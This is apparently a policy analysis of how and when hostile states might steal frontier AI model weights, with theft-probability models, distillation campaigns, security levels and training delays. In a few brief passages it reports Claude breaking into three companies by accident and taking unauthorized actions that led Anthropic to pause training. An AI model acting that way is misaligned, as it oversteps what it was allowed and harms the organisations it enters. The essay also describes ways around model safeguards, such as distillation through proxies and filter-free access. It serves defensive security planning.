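In the second row the state's tools have not improved, and the theft becomes worthwhile only because the model is more valuable. The state breaks even at a 15% chance of success before the jump and 7.5% after it. A lab whose model doubles in value therefore has to halve the attackers' chance of success to be as unattractive a target as before. Cheaper hacking matters much less here. Even if the operation were free, the state's expected cost would fall only to $50 million, because most of it comes from the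 risk of exposure.

Some states have probably already decided that frontier models are worth stealing. For them, a jump in models' hacking ability affects how much effort to put into the theft. A state that would have targeted a lab with routine OC4 operations could instead use an OC5 operation, which it reserves for a few targets. The lab would then need SL5 where SL4 might have been enough, so the security date would be later, while better tools would make the offence date earlier.

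A jump in hacking ability also gives the lab more reason to protect itself, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the lab can respond quickly only with measures that don't require new buildings or chips.

### Cheaper ways to get a model's abilities

A state will compare theft with the alternatives, of which distillation is the most common. Distillation is usually legitimate. For example, Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series (Toner 2026, testimony to a Senate committee). Academics also distil the major companies' models for research.

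In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The companies sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide the customer's identity, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If one route stopped working, their software switched to another.

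The agencies concluded that distillation was at the core of these companies' AI development and made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. Anthropic itself has accused seven Chinese labs of distillation since February, including Xiaomi, according to CyberScoop. China rejects such accusations. When a White House memo made a similar one in April (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

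The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that autumn. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. If this is an error, it is little reason to doubt that the distillation campaigns happened, since Anthropic has described them too.

It is less clear how much ability a model gains from distillation, a question Just Security also raises. Kimi K3 is a partial test. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stronger filters against misuse. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best models at writing exploits, but Moonshot had had little time to use the data, since Mythos 5 dates from June. By the end of the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro was doing about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's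 newer cyber ranges.

Distillation and open-weight models can therefore give a patient state much of a released model's hacking skill within about half a year. The state also risks little. The agencies' three immediate recommendations were that AI companies detect distillation campaigns, subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers, and share information. If the worst likely outcome is a closed account or a bad answer, L is far smaller than for a break-in.

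Unauthorised access is another easy way to use a restricted model. According to The Next Web, the data-labelling contractors whom Anthropic caught in April 2026 had used Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. But they never obtained the weights, so they could not keep using the model once Anthropic cut off their access.

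A state with only temporary access to a model could still use its outputs to train a model of its own, which it would keep. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model's ability at coding, hacking or biology. Over two weeks, 10,000 transcripts is about 700 a day, which software could easily collect. Nothing reported about the contractors suggests that they tried this.

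### What happens when a lab closes these routes

According to the blogger's summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as other ways to use or copy its models become harder. Stricter identity checks make it harder to open fraudulent accounts. Keeping customers' data for 30 days would help Anthropic spot misuse that is visible only across many requests. To hinder distillation, Anthropic shortens the model's written reasoning before customers see it, so a model trained to copy it has less to learn from.

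In Anthropic's tests, these defences clearly reduced how much a copying model improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In mid-July the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic did not yet consider them highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them.

In the table, blocking distillation would move the state from the fourth row back to the second. The model's extra value would double from $400 million to $800 million, and theft would again be worth attempting, even though neither the model nor the attackers had improved. Filters also increase the extra value of stealing the model, because they make a paid account less useful for hacking, while a thief can remove the safeguards from stolen weights, which are therefore worth as much as before.

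This effect is probably weaker because the companies that distil models are not the ones who would steal them. The six companies can open accounts and rent proxies, but they may not have spies or a stock of zero-days. If Moonshot lost access to Claude, an intelligence service would have to decide that replacing that access was worth an operation. That could well happen. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood called China's methods of acquiring American AI "inherently escalatory" and expected its national security agencies to eventually give them substantial support.

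None of this is a good reason to allow distillation, which would certainly give away some of the model's abilities to reduce the chance of theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also notes that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But a lab that blocks distillation should protect its weights better at the same time.

### Whether the thief has the tools in time

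A state that wants to steal the best hacking model can't yet use it for the theft. In the earlier example, an equivalent became available six to nine months after the lab had its model. During that time, the lab can use its model to look for flaws in its own defences, while the state has to use older tools. This advantage is the best reason to doubt that states will gain the motive and the means to steal a model at the same time.

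The advantage is smaller when several labs have equally capable models. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests within weeks, and Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. A state could use one company's released model to help steal another company's unreleased one, if it could get around the safeguards. An OC4 operation may last a year, so the state could also start with older tools and switch to better ones later.

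The delay would also matter less after a first theft. A state that stole a strong hacking model could use it straight away to attack the same lab or its competitors. This makes a hacking model worth more to a thief than a model that cost as much to train but is mainly good at, say, legal work.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

AI models become outdated quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a state could train its own model to match a stolen one with an eighth of the computing the original needed. The leading labs also use about five times as much computing for training each year as they did the year before, so their newest models would soon be well ahead of the stolen one.

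Suppose the $800 million model in the table loses half its value every six months. If the theft takes a year, the model is worth only $200 million by the end, and a 10% chance of getting it is worth $20 million, far less than the $60 million expected cost. If the theft takes two months, the same chance is worth about $63 million, slightly more than the expected cost. The theft isn't worth attempting if it would take more than about two and a half months.

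A quick loss of value therefore discourages slow operations, but it does little to deter a state that already has a bribed employee or an infected device inside the lab. Such a state can try to copy the model in the first weeks, when it is worth most. A lab that tightens its security only after a jump in capability may not find that employee or device in time.

The cost of running a stolen model is less of a deterrent when a state wants it for hacking. Offering the model to the whole country would take a great many chips, but the state's hackers would need far fewer. Going by AISI's cost estimates for its cyber ranges, an intelligence service could afford thousands of hacking attempts even if a newer model cost several times more to run.

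A state may also value a model that only it has. Anthropic, writing about open-weight models, suggested that the most dangerous model might be one a company trained in secret for only China's military and security ministry. A stolen model could serve the same purpose. Defenders can test their systems against an open-weight model, but they might not know that a state had stolen one. The state could also distil the stolen model without limits, using its full written reasoning.

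### Stealing the ideas instead

A state might prefer to steal a lab's research ideas rather than its weights. Weights take up terabytes, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. An idea can also improve every model the state trains afterwards, so the best ideas may be worth more than any single model.

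A state can use a stolen training method only if it has the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. Stolen methods are therefore more useful to China than to a state without a strong AI industry. Such a state could use stolen weights much sooner than stolen methods. Some methods also lose their advantage within weeks because other researchers discover them independently.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to measure what an idea is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a case of better methods making up for a lack of hardware, because its models competed with leading American ones with about a tenth of the computing. The American agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek distilled. Both explanations could be partly right, since Brass-Gershovich's team counts distillation among the methods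 that helped.

The link between the two timetables is weaker for stealing ideas than for stealing weights. A jump in AI's abilities makes the methods behind it more valuable, but better hacking tools add little if an employee can reveal those methods in conversation. China might therefore put more effort into recruiting researchers and less into copying weights.

A lab can't rely on that, because a state can try to steal both the weights and the ideas behind them. An intruder in the research network might find notes on the training method and a route to the weights, and the weights can reveal some of the ideas used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting ideas as an addition to weight security, so a lab still has to protect its weights first.

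### Models that a lab never releases

A state has the most reason to steal a model when the lab keeps it to itself. Outsiders can't buy access to it or distil it through fraudulent accounts, so the state would have to steal it, find an insider who can use it, or wait until another model matches it.

Anthropic's Model 2, for example, solved 62.8% of a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. It was only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, which thezvi suspects is an underestimate. The model may therefore be worth more to a state that wants to speed up its own AI research than its general score suggests. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, so a lab may have several such models at once.

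Secrecy may delay states' interest in an unreleased model by keeping them from learning that it exists. But Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2, and a Russian-speaking criminal group has already attacked AI companies to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model. That group wanted to use the model and was not known to be seeking its weights. No public case shows a state deciding to steal weights because a model had become better at hacking, so the argument that hacking ability motivates theft rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

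On that reasoning, the link is moderate for a model that is about to go on sale, because a state can get much of its value by waiting. It is strong for a model that a lab keeps for its own use, especially if the state already has a way into the lab's systems. In both cases the weights become valuable when training produces them, which may be months before a release or a formal rating. A lab should therefore secure a training run for the most capable model it might plausibly produce, and have that security working before the first checkpoint worth stealing. Mythos Preview was well above the trend in hacking skill, so the lab should also allow for a model that turns out better than it expects. If the lab's best site can't provide that security, postponing the run would be safer than training the model there and trying to protect it afterwards.

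## What a period of exposure would look like

If a lab trains a model worth stealing before it can protect it, the risk grows with every month of exposure. The length of the exposed interval is

W = S − (L + A)

where S is the security date, L is the date when a lab first has AI good enough to breach its own defences, and A is the access lag before a foreign state can use equally good AI. L + A is the offence date. If W is negative, the lab became secure in time.

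Suppose that thefts succeed at a constant average rate of r per year during the interval. The chance of at least one theft is then

P = 1 − exp(−rW)

with W in years. A rate of 0.3 could mean three attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. At that rate the chance of a theft is about 36% over 18 months and 14% over six months.

### Early, middle and late dates

The security dates in the table come from the earlier examples of labs that start work in January 2027. The earliest is for a site that only runs a finished model, the middle one is for training at SL5, and the latest is for work that takes RAND's five years. For the offence dates, a lab has the necessary AI at the start of 2027, 2028 or 2029, and a state has an equivalent six months later. Each cell gives the exposed interval and the chance of theft at r = 0.3.

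| | State has the AI in July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab secure at the end of December 2028 | 18 months, 36% | 6 months, 14% | Secure in time |
| End of June 2030 | 36 months, 59% | 24 months, 45% | 12 months, 26% |
| January 2032 | 54 months, 74% | 42 months, 65% | 30 months, 53% |

The lab avoids exposure in only one of the nine cases, which needs the earliest security date and the latest offence date.

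In the middle case, the chance of theft is 45%. Varying only the security date gives a range of 14% to 65%, while varying only the offence date gives a range of 26% to 59%. The security date matters more here, and it is also the date a lab can influence most. The access lag matters least, since lengthening it from six months to nine would lower the chance only from 45% to 41%.

The theft rate matters more than either date. Over the same 24 months, a rate of 0.1 thefts a year gives an 18% chance of at least one theft, and a rate of 1 gives an 86% chance. Nobody has measured this rate, and both values are plausible. If states aimed ten OC4 operations a year at one lab and each had a 10% chance of success, the rate would be 1.

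Halving the theft rate (r) helps as much as halving the interval (W), because the formula multiplies the two. Either would lower the middle case from 45% to 26%. Reaching SL5 a year sooner might take a national programme, but Anthropic needed only a few months in 2026 to block outgoing traffic by default and reduce standing access to its weights. Measures like these probably lower the theft rate, though nobody knows by how much.

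The formula leaves out thefts before the offence date, when a state could still steal a model without much help from AI. It also covers only one lab. If three labs had equally good models and each independently faced a theft rate of 0.3 a year for two years, the chance that at least one lost its weights would be 83%. The chance would be lower if the same attackers had to divide their time among the three.

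### If the interval is already open

The period of exposure has probably already begun for the routine state operations that SL4 is meant to stop. The reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and since November 2026 anyone has been able to download a model roughly as good at hacking as Mythos 5. AI hasn't clearly beaten a live security team, but a state that already has skilled hackers can leave the hardest steps to them and use AI for the rest.

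*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Even if that is right, an informant on the staff may not have access to the model weights.

Suppose the interval opened in December 2026 and a lab reaches SL4 in June 2028. The June 2028 date is an assumption, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said when it will reach SL4. The interval would last 18 months, and the chance of theft during it would be 36% at r = 0.3.

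The lab might notice very little. It might see an employee's account logging in at odd hours, or slightly more outgoing traffic than usual, and find an innocent explanation. Cain (2026) reports in *China has subverted the AI race* that two of the three companies that Claude broke into by accident in 2026 did not know until Anthropic told them. The first break-in was in April, and Anthropic reported all three on 30 July. A frontier lab should have better monitoring than those companies, but a state would try much harder to hide.

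An intelligence agency might learn of the theft before the lab does, for example by intercepting messages in the thief's country. It might then tell only a few people at the lab, to protect its source. The public might see only a foreign model that suddenly improved, and distillation could explain that just as well. If the state that stole the model used it only inside its own intelligence service, the public wouldn't see even that improvement.

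### If it opens with the next generation and closes around 2029

Perhaps today's AI would not help much in an attack on a lab, but the next generation will. Suppose a lab finishes a model in mid-2027 that can breach the lab's own current defences, and a hostile state has an equivalent in January 2028. If the lab started building and vetting in January 2027 and could use chips already on sale, it would finish at the end of 2029. It would therefore be exposed for two years, with a 45% chance of theft at r = 0.3. Moving finished models to an isolated site at the end of 2028 would cut their exposure to one year and the chance that any of them is stolen to 26%.

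In this scenario, the lab would get some warning, because its own model would beat its security team in a test about half a year before a state could use an equally good one. The lab could then lock down its network and ask the government for approved buildings and faster vetting. Officials would have to decide quickly whether to help one company or all of them. Customers would see later releases, stricter identity checks and slower service from the strongest models.

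A lab might discover a March 2028 theft only in 2029, when it searched its old logs with better AI. By then the state would have had the model for a year. Anthropic found its three accidental break-ins through a similar search of 141,006 test runs, but a lab can find only what it recorded and kept. If it found the theft, it could close the route the thief used, replace its passwords and keys, and run its own copy of the model to find the software flaws that the thief had probably found too.

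The most valuable models may arrive early in this interval or before it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, such a model would exist at least a year before the earliest security date in the table.

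But their forecast has moved a lot. Until recently, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Faster research at American labs might also increase their lead over foreign labs. That would lengthen the access lag and delay the start of the interval, though a theft would cancel that advantage.

### If it never closes

A lab might finish its secure buildings in 2029 and find that they would have stopped attackers in 2027 but no longer can. On AISI's trends, AI's time horizon in hacking grows 8- to 34-fold in two years. Even before AI became good at hacking, some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

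If a lab's defences only kept pace with its attackers, so that the theft rate stayed at 0.3 a year, the chance of at least one theft would reach 78% after five years and keep rising towards certainty. If the lab instead halved the rate every year, starting from 0.3, the chance of ever losing a model would level off at about 35%, even though the lab would never have a security date.

Some defences also depend little on the attacker's skill. A data diode lets data flow in only one direction, so even a skilled hacker has no return path to find, and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave slows every thief equally. These defences could hold against AI that defeats any software barrier. Attackers would then put more effort into bribing technicians and tampering with equipment, where AI helps less. A period of exposure that never ends therefore seems more likely at sites that train models,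 where people constantly bring in code and data, than at sites that only run them.

In a period of exposure, labs would repeatedly announce better security and then discover new ways around it. Governments would probably start planning as if hostile states had copies of American models, perhaps about a year old. The public might hear of several thefts or of none. A long time without reported thefts would be reassuring only if the labs had shown in tests that they could detect one.

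### What a six-week delay buys

The most direct way to shorten the period of exposure is to postpone the model that would be worth stealing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) says the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

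Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

These figures differ so much because Amodei's six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while Lifland's estimate is the delay to the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland's estimate also assumes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Researchers can still improve their methods, train existing models further and run experiments on chips that the large run would have used. When the run starts in January, it can use what they have learned, which makes up most of the lost time. *Delaying Internal Deployments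 Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang".

A shorter wait can have a larger effect if it applies to every model. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

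In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the low end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. They say the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

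All of these delays are far shorter than the two years a lab needs to prepare a secure site. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

For theft, though, the value of a delay depends mainly on what the lab does with the time. A model can't be stolen before it exists, but at r = 0.3, six fewer weeks of exposure avoids only about a 3% chance of theft. If Anthropic used the six weeks to halve the theft rate for the next 18 months, the chance of theft over that period would fall from 36% to 20%. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team Anthropic reassigned to strengthening its defences earlier in the year had to meet certain security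 exit criteria. It would make more sense to end the training delay when the new defences pass a similar test than on a date in January.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Even if that's true, the security work would be useful.

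### Isolation, government help and deterrence

Moving the strongest model to one or two isolated sites would lower its theft rate, but the lab first needs such a site. It can restrict internal use of a new model much sooner. Under annawang's proposal, nobody could use a new version except for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the lab had filed the version's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90. It is meant to give testers time to find dangerous behaviour. It does not prevent theft by itself, because the weights already exist, but a lab could use the time to keep them in one place with very few people near them, just when they are most valuable to a thief.

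Governments can help with the slow tasks, such as vetting staff and providing approved buildings. China may find this easier. Dean expects China to reach SL5 a few months before the United States, partly because it concentrates its national AI effort in one development zone while American data centres are more spread out. Amodei wants a law that requires companies to assess security risks each time they start training a frontier model and lets the government block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas. The start of training is the right time to check the risk of theft, because the lab can still improve its security before there is anything to steal.

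Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the thief. In the earlier example, a state had an expected gain of $80 million from a theft and an expected cost of $60 million, of which $50 million came from a 50% chance of losing $100 million if exposed. Doubling the loss from exposure would raise the expected cost to $110 million and make the theft not worth attempting. But if the chance of exposure then fell to 20%, the expected cost would be only $50 million, and the theft would be worth attempting again. Deterrence therefore depends on both better monitoring and a credible threat of sanctions.

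*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different kind of deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to gain sole control of advanced AI. This might make states more cautious about racing, but SL5 would make the threat harder to carry out. The defences that keep out thieves would also keep out many saboteurs, who would then have to rely more on insiders or physical attacks.

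A lab can also reduce the damage from a theft it fails to prevent. If it uses its model to find flaws in important software and the owners fix them, a thief using a stolen copy will find fewer flaws left to exploit. Project Glasswing already does this, though fixes have been slow.

### The dispute over security and speed

Strict security slows research. Researchers on an isolated network can't freely download code, share results or try out ideas on the weights. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a lab that slowed down too much could lose the lead its security was meant to protect.

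Harjas (2026) argues the opposite in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. If labs race to build an automated AI researcher before they can keep out states, China can steal it and their lead disappears when it matters most. The labs would then have no spare time to spend on safety. An earlier essay, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, likewise argued that the huge investment in American AI would be wasted if a rival could copy the weights. Harjas overstates how easily a state could steal the labs' secrets by citing a startup's break-in at OpenAI, which did not reach the weights. But the argument about the lead doesn't depend on theft being easy.

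The two sides disagree mainly about the rate of theft and how much security slows research. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of its foreign rivals and a theft would wipe out that lead. Suppose also that strict security would reduce the chance of theft over two years to 10% but slow the lab's research. The table shows the largest slowdown that would still leave the lab with as large an expected lead as it would have without strict security.

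| Theft rate without strict security | Chance of theft in two years | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 18% | 3% |
| 0.3 a year | 45% | 15% |
| 1 a year | 86% | 32% |

If thefts are rare, even a small slowdown does more harm than good, whereas at a rate of 1 the lab should accept losing almost a third of its speed. The example somewhat overstates the harm from theft, because a thief still needs chips to run and improve the model, and the lab continues to advance. But it also treats slower research purely as a loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down anyway so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

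The objection to strict security is more convincing when one lab acts alone. A 15% slowdown over two years would set a lab back 3.6 months, which could be its entire lead over its American competitors. A rule that applied to all American labs would remove this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game the measure.

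A rule that covered all American labs would still not cover Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. Weight security poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The slow work takes two to five years, so a lab that stopped all research until it had finished would lose a lead of 6–12 months long before then.

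A lab can do much of that work without slowing its researchers. Ordering chips, constructing shielded buildings and vetting staff cost money but hardly affect research until people have to move onto the isolated network. A lab could start all three now and decide how strictly to isolate its researchers later, when it knows better how much isolation would slow them down.
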